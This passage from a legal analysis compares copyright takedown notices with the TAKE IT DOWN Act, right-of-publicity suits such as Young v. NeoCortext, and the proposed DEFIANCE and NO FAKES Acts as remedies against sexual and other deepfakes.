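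The main safeguard against wrongful takedowns is the counter-notice, which works better for a journalist than for someone who posts sexual fakes. A journalist already publishes under her own name, so she loses little by giving a host her address. But her story may be stale by the time the host can restore it, and Google doesn't have to restore a search result. The penalty for knowingly false notices does little for her if she can't find out who sent one.

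Removing content without requiring proof of copyright ownership invites abuse, but it also helps victims of sexual face swaps. In the audit, X acted on copyright reports from senders who probably owned no copyright. If platforms demanded proof, they would stop more false notices against journalists, but studios and performers would wait longer for removals, and a woman who had filmed herself on a phone might have no document proving that she owned the footage.

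Mistaken takedowns can also hurt performers. A match from fingerprinting software can't show whether the owner gave permission. If a performer had licensed her own footage for a consensual swap, a removal firm working for a distributor could still get the video taken down.

### Satire

In June 2019, the artists Bill Posters and Daniel Howe posted a fake video of Kim Kardashian in which she seemed to say she loved manipulating people online for money. It was part of *Spectre*, an exhibition about companies that collect personal data. They made it by altering an interview Kardashian gave to *Vogue*. YouTube removed the video after a copyright claim by *Vogue*'s publisher, Condé Nast.

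People often cite the video as an example of copyright defeating a deepfake. The artists used footage of Kardashian herself and changed what she appeared to say, so it wasn't a face swap. In copyright terms, though, it is nearly the same as a face swap, since both keep someone else's footage and alter part of the face.

The artists had a reasonable fair use argument, but they were mocking Kardashian and the data industry rather than the interview, which would count against them more heavily after *Warhol*. YouTube removed the video before any judge considered the argument.

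The same artists made a fake video of Mark Zuckerberg from CBS footage. CBS complained to Facebook about the unauthorised use of its trademark, but Facebook left the video up on Instagram. The two platforms had different policies, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits the general pattern that copyright complaints work when other complaints don't.

In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), which concerned a mother's 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. But an owner who honestly believes that the use isn't fair has met this duty, even if the belief is unreasonable. A media company that dislikes a joke made from its footage can usually meet this standard, because its lawyers can honestly doubt that the joke is fair use.

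This is the most serious objection for face swaps in general, because satirists work with famous footage, which large companies own and monitor. It has little force for sexual face swaps, which seldom mock anything, even if the maker calls them parody. A court might still hesitate over a short sexual fake that ridiculed a politician for hypocrisy.

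## When is copyright still useful now that other laws cover deepfakes?

The objections to using copyright to protect privacy are mostly arguments for giving the person shown her own claim, and Congress has now done that for intimate images. Under the Take It Down Act, the streamer could herself ask a website to remove the sex video, without finding out which studio made the film or persuading it to help. Copyright remains useful mainly for fakes, people and services that the Act doesn't cover.

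### What the Take It Down Act requires

The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" online, meaning an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone made or altered by computer and that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a real one. President Trump signed the Act on May 19, 2025, and its criminal part took effect at once. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must prove that she didn't consent to the image's publication, that she hadn't voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, that it doesn't concern a matter of public interest, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is under 18, and the court must order the offender to compensate the victim.

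A crude face swap with a flickering jaw may fall outside this definition. A maker might also argue that a caption admitting the fake lets a reasonable viewer tell it from a real video. A court could accept or reject that argument, because the Act doesn't mention captions and its test concerns the image "viewed as a whole".

The second part of the Act gave websites that count as "covered platforms" until May 19, 2026 to set up a process for removal requests. The person shown, or someone she authorises, must sign the request, identify the image well enough for the platform to find it, give contact details, and state a good-faith belief that she didn't consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. The duty covers fakes because the Act defines a "digital forgery" as a kind of intimate image, although this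 part of the Act never uses the term. It arguably also covers crude fakes that would not support a prosecution.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers platforms that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for material that users post, including porn sites that host users' videos. It excludes email, broadband providers, and most sites whose operators select the content. However, it does cover sites that regularly publish intimate imagery without consent, even if their operators choose the videos, so a new MrDeepFakes could not avoid the Act by calling itself a curated library. According to *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the Act probably covers messaging and gaming services too. The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade body, published its *Reminder* before the deadline.

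### Enforcement so far

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty. A platform that breaks it can owe up to $53,088 per violation, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. If the FTC counted each ignored request separately, ten could cost a platform more than half a million dollars. The money would go to the government, and the Act doesn't let the victim sue the platform.

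In the week before the deadline, the FTC sent reminders to Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and others (ABA Journal, *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*, 2026; FTC, 2026). On May 19 it opened a website where victims can complain about platforms that ignore valid removal requests or offer no way to make one (FTC, 2026). It then wrote to 12 "nudify" sites, urging them to comply immediately (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply*, 2026). In its template for these letters, the FTC complains that the site gives people no process for requesting removal, but adds that the letter isn't a formal finding that the site broke the law.

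The nudify letters show that the agency reads "covered platform" broadly, but the Act gives it limited power over the tools themselves. The removal duty applies to images published on a platform, so a site could keep selling software that undresses people in photos as long as it had a working request form and removed whatever victims reported.

Around the deadline, the FTC announced letters and a complaints site, but no penalties. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many requests platforms receive or how often they meet the 48-hour limit, so removals under the Act can't yet be compared with removals under copyright notices. LeoDex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law*, a technology news item, reports a first conviction in April 2026, of someone in Ohio who had used AI.

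Some victims still find the laws inadequate. In November 2026 the media personality Paris Hilton told reporters at the Capitol that "the laws aren't protecting us". CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reports her estimate that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her are online. Even if every platform removed reported fakes within two days, she or her staff would first have to find each one that wasn't an identical copy of a fake already reported.

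### A removal request and a copyright notice

| | Copyright notice | Take It Down request |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send it | The owner of the copied work, or an agent | The identifiable person shown, or an agent |
| What it covers | Any copied work, sexual or not | Intimate images, real or fake |
| Deadline | "Expeditiously", with no fixed limit | 48 hours |
| Other copies | Only those that the notice identifies | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
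| Search engines | Delist the page | Probably outside the Act |
| Counter-notice | Yes, and the host may have to restore the material | None |
| Foreign hosts | Many of the large ones comply; small ones often don't | Same duty on paper, but the FTC must be able to reach the company |
| Money for the sender | The owner can sue the infringer, for up to $150,000 per work if she registered in time | Nothing from the platform; compensation if a court convicts the poster |
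| False claims | A sender who knowingly lies can owe damages | No specific penalty |

For a woman whose face is in a sexual face swap, the most important change is who may send the request. The shorter deadline matters less, at least on big platforms, because X was already acting on copyright reports within about a day in the audit.

The Act also gives platforms a more direct reason to comply with removal requests than copyright does after *Cox*. A platform violates the Act simply by failing to reasonably comply with a valid request, and the FTC doesn't have to show that the platform intended to help anyone harm the victim.

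The Act has no counter-notice procedure, so a victim who uses it never has to choose between suing the uploader and seeing the video return. The Act also doesn't require the platform to send her details to the uploader, though it doesn't forbid this.

The same feature makes abuse easier. The sender of a notice must declare good faith, but not under penalty of perjury, and the Act has no equivalent of the copyright rule that makes people liable for damages if they knowingly lie in a notice. A platform that removes an image in good faith isn't liable, even if the image turns out to be lawful. So a former partner could pretend to act for an independent performer and have her own videos taken down, and she would have to rely on the site's internal appeals to get them back. Critics of false copyright notices have a stronger case against the Act, although it can't be used to remove a news article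 that contains no intimate picture.

Search engines look like the clearest gap in the Act. It doesn't name them, and they don't mainly provide a forum for users' posts. Google delists sexual fakes when the person shown asks, but it does so under its own policy, which it could change.

### Is the performer an "identifiable individual"?

Only an "identifiable individual" can use the Act. To qualify, a person must appear "in whole or in part" in the intimate image, and her "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic" must be displayed in connection with it. The Act gives a unique birthmark or other recognisable feature as examples of such a characteristic.

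The woman whose face was inserted easily meets the second condition. A defendant might argue that she doesn't "appear" in the film because she was never in front of the camera, but the definition of a digital forgery expressly includes altered versions of real pictures. It would make little sense to exclude the person the alteration depicts.

The performer has the opposite problem, because her body plainly appears but the swap has removed the feature by which most people would recognise her. A performer with a well-known tattoo, like Silverstein's client, should still qualify. Jennifer's case is harder. Facial recognition software still matched her after the swap, but the Act doesn't say who has to be able to recognise a feature, and a court might not count one that only software can detect. The garish wall by which she recognised the video isn't a characteristic of hers.

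The words "in connection with" suggest that the identifying feature needn't be inside the image, so a performer might qualify if the page also showed her own face, for example in a before-and-after comparison. No court appears to have ruled on this.

She must also say that she didn't consent. The Act defines consent as her own voluntary authorisation, which must cover the publication of this image. A site might point out that she agreed to make and sell the original film, but that is different from agreeing that a stranger may post it with another woman's face. A studio contract that permits any use with any technology would weaken her argument against a swap that the studio itself had licensed.

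The criminal part is less useful to a porn performer, because prosecutors must show that the person hadn't voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a commercial setting, and she had. The removal part has no such condition, so a tattooed performer may be able to get a video removed within 48 hours even if nobody could be prosecuted for showing her body in it. A performer without a recognisable mark probably has to rely on copyright.

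### Suing over a likeness: *Young v. NeoCortext*

A right of publicity claim does not require nudity or ownership of the footage. Kyland Young, a former contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, brought the leading US case about a face-swap app. He sued NeoCortext, whose app Reface lets users put their own faces on the people in film and television clips. Young was in the performer's position, because the app's catalogue included clips of him in which users could replace his face with theirs.

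Young sued in April 2023 under a California statute that forbids using someone's likeness in advertising without consent. Reface was free, but it stamped "made with reface app" on each result, and users had to pay to remove the stamp. Young called the stamped clips "teasers" for the paid version in his complaint, according to the trial court's decision on FindLaw. He had never agreed to appear in the app or received any money from it.

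NeoCortext replied that federal copyright law displaced his claim. Section 301 of the Copyright Act stops states from creating their own versions of copyright. Without such a rule, anyone who appeared in a film could use state law to block its distribution, and the copyright owner's right to license it would be worth much less. Courts in California reject a state claim as displaced if it concerns the kind of subject matter that copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one of the copyright owner's rights, such as copying or public display.

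In *Maloney v. T3Media* (2017), former college basketball players sued a company that sold photographs of their games. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright displaced their claim because they were really trying to control the sale of the pictures. Rebecca Tushnet's blog post *court finds ROP claim preempted where model initially consented* (2026) describes a similar decision about a model who agreed to pose for "Hot Girl Summer" swimwear advertisements and later sued over where the pictures appeared. The court held that copyright displaced her claim, reasoning that because she had collaborated on the advertisements, she could not use her right of publicity ("ROP" in the title) to block their intended use. It declined to follow *Toney v. L'Oreal* (2005), in which an appeals court in Chicago let a model sue over an advertisement that ran longer than she had agreed.

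In *Kyland Young v. Neocortext, Inc*, decided on December 5, 2024, three Ninth Circuit judges let Young's claim proceed, holding that it concerned his name and likeness, which aren't works of authorship. He objected to NeoCortext using him to sell subscriptions, not to anyone distributing *Big Brother*, and *Maloney* itself had distinguished claims about advertising and merchandise. A Perkins Coie commentary on the trial court's decision makes the same distinction between using a person's identity and selling a copyrighted picture.

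The judges also rejected, for the time being, the argument that the clips were "transformative" under California law, which protects a new work that uses a celebrity's likeness only as raw material. A jury could find that the clips were not transformative, since they showed Young in the role that had made him known. For performers, the most interesting part of the ruling is that the court was willing to assume the finished clip still used Young's likeness, even though the face in it belongs to the user. The court didn't discuss this point directly, so a performer can cite the case but can't treat the question as settled.

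Her claim would be harder than his for several reasons. The statute requires the defendant to have knowingly used the plaintiff's likeness. Users could search Reface's catalogue for particular people, which suggested that the company knew whose clips it had. Someone who takes footage from a free porn site may not know who is in it. If she tried to stop an altered film from circulating, the maker would compare her to the basketball players in *Maloney*. Her best target would be a site that used the clip to sell something. The streamer is safer from the *Maloney* defence because she never appeared in the studio's film, so she isn't trying to control the distribution of a recording of herself.

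The ruling has limited weight because it is unpublished, so it isn't binding precedent, and because the court decided only that Young's allegations were plausible enough for the case to continue. The case was on hold during the appeal, according to The Fashion Law's list of filings, and Bloomberg Law's *Novel AI Face-Swapping App Challenge Can Resume in Federal Court* (2024) reported its return to the trial court. No decision on the merits appears to have followed.

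Defendants continue to raise copyright as a defense. When Greene accused Google of exploiting his distinctive voice, Google argued that his claims were really about copying his sound recordings. Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026) reports his reply that he was complaining about the use of his voice, not about any recording.

### What the DEFIANCE Act would add

The Take It Down Act doesn't let victims sue the people who make fakes, but the DEFIANCE Act would. The Senate passed it unanimously on January 13, 2026, during the uproar over sexual images made with Grok (Bloomberg Government, *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images*, 2026). The House had not voted on it by early December, and the bill gives nobody any rights until it becomes law.

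According to Semblen's bill-tracking page *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), the bill would let a person shown in a sexual deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The defendant would need to have known that she hadn't consented, or to have recklessly ignored that possibility. She could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and would have ten years to sue. A court could seal the files and let her use a pseudonym.

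The DEFIANCE Act's lower damages figure equals the maximum statutory damages for wilful copyright infringement, but it would be a fixed sum and wouldn't depend on registration. The Act would also settle the argument about captions, because labelling an image as fake would not be a defence.

The deepfake bill that the Senate passed in January would not make platforms liable (Riverfront Times, *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January*, 2026). A victim would still have to identify whoever made the video and hope that person could pay.

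### The NO FAKES Act and the Danish proposal

The NO FAKES Act would also cover fakes that aren't sexual. It would give everyone a federal right in their own voice and visual likeness, which they could license to others. The 2026 version is the fourth in about three years, counting a discussion draft, according to the law firm Manatt's commentary *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). Platforms would have to remove unlicensed replicas, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), and could be liable for up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026).

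McDermott (2026), in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, describes the new right as intellectual property. A federal intellectual property right would fall within the exception to Section 230 even on the Ninth Circuit's narrow reading, so a schoolteacher with no commercial image to protect could make the kind of demand that today only the owner of the footage can make.

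The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026. On September 30, Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, tried to pass what was evidently the same bill on the Senate floor, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Neither chamber has passed it.

The 2025 text might help performers, because it covered a recording in which a person really appeared if someone had materially altered the character of the performance. A face swap could fit that description. But the text also required that viewers could readily identify the person, so a performer with no visible identifying mark would meet the same obstacle as under the Take It Down Act. Because the right can be licensed, studios would probably also ask for it in their contracts, as they already do with other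 rights.

Denmark has proposed adding a similar right to its copyright law. In June 2025 its culture minister, Jakob Engel-Schmidt, announced a plan to give people control over realistic digital imitations of their face, body and voice, with exceptions for parody and satire. They could demand removal and claim compensation, whether or not the fake was sexual. The government planned for the law to take effect on March 31, 2026. Unlike existing copyright, it would give a Danish streamer in the same position a right over imitations of her face, even if she didn't own the footage. It would do little for the performer, because the source footage shows her real body, not an imitation.

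### Where copyright still helps

Suppose the stranger had put the streamer's face on a television presenter to make her seem to recommend a fraudulent investment. The Take It Down Act wouldn't apply, because the video contains no nudity. If she could find him, she could sue over the use of her likeness in an advertisement, but to get the video removed quickly she would be relying on the platform's rules against impersonation. The broadcaster could send a copyright notice the same day, and it has its own reason to, since the clip also misuses its programme. The same applies to a video that shows someone making an invented confession or a politician delivering a racist rant. Until Congress passes something like the NO FAKES Act, the owner of the footage is often the only person with a clear federal claim against a fake like this.

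Copyright also remains the better tool for performers who own their work. An independent creator can report a face swap of her own video even if nothing in it, such as a tattoo, still identifies her. The women who won the rights to their GirlsDoPorn videos can do the same. Because the company deceived them, they may also qualify under the Take It Down Act, but only if something in the altered video still identifies them.

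A footage owner's copyright notice can get a page removed from Google's search results, which the new law doesn't require. This is most useful for a fake on a small foreign site that ignores both copyright notices and requests under the new law. The FTC can threaten the site's operator with penalties, but would have trouble collecting them from someone with a hidden name and no American assets. Google can remove the page from its results without the site's cooperation, and the notice gives it a legal reason to do so in addition to its own policy. For a sexual fake, the streamer can ask Google to act under that policy while the studio sends a copyright notice.

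Copyright is also the only one of these laws that gives an owner with money a ready way to pursue the uploader. A studio can subpoena the uploader's identity and then sue for damages. The streamer can do neither under the Take It Down Act, which leaves punishment to prosecutors. Any damages would go to the studio, though, and the streamer would get a share only if the studio agreed.

Copyright is also still useful to footage owners against face-swap apps that supply their own clips. The Take It Down Act covers published intimate images, so it doesn't apply to an app that sells joke versions of film scenes, and *Young* protects only people whose likenesses the company used for its own promotion. The owner of the clips can object to the use of every one, as Chen did in Shanghai. If the owner has licensed the clips to the app, copyright no longer helps, and the people in them have only the kind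 of claim that Young made.
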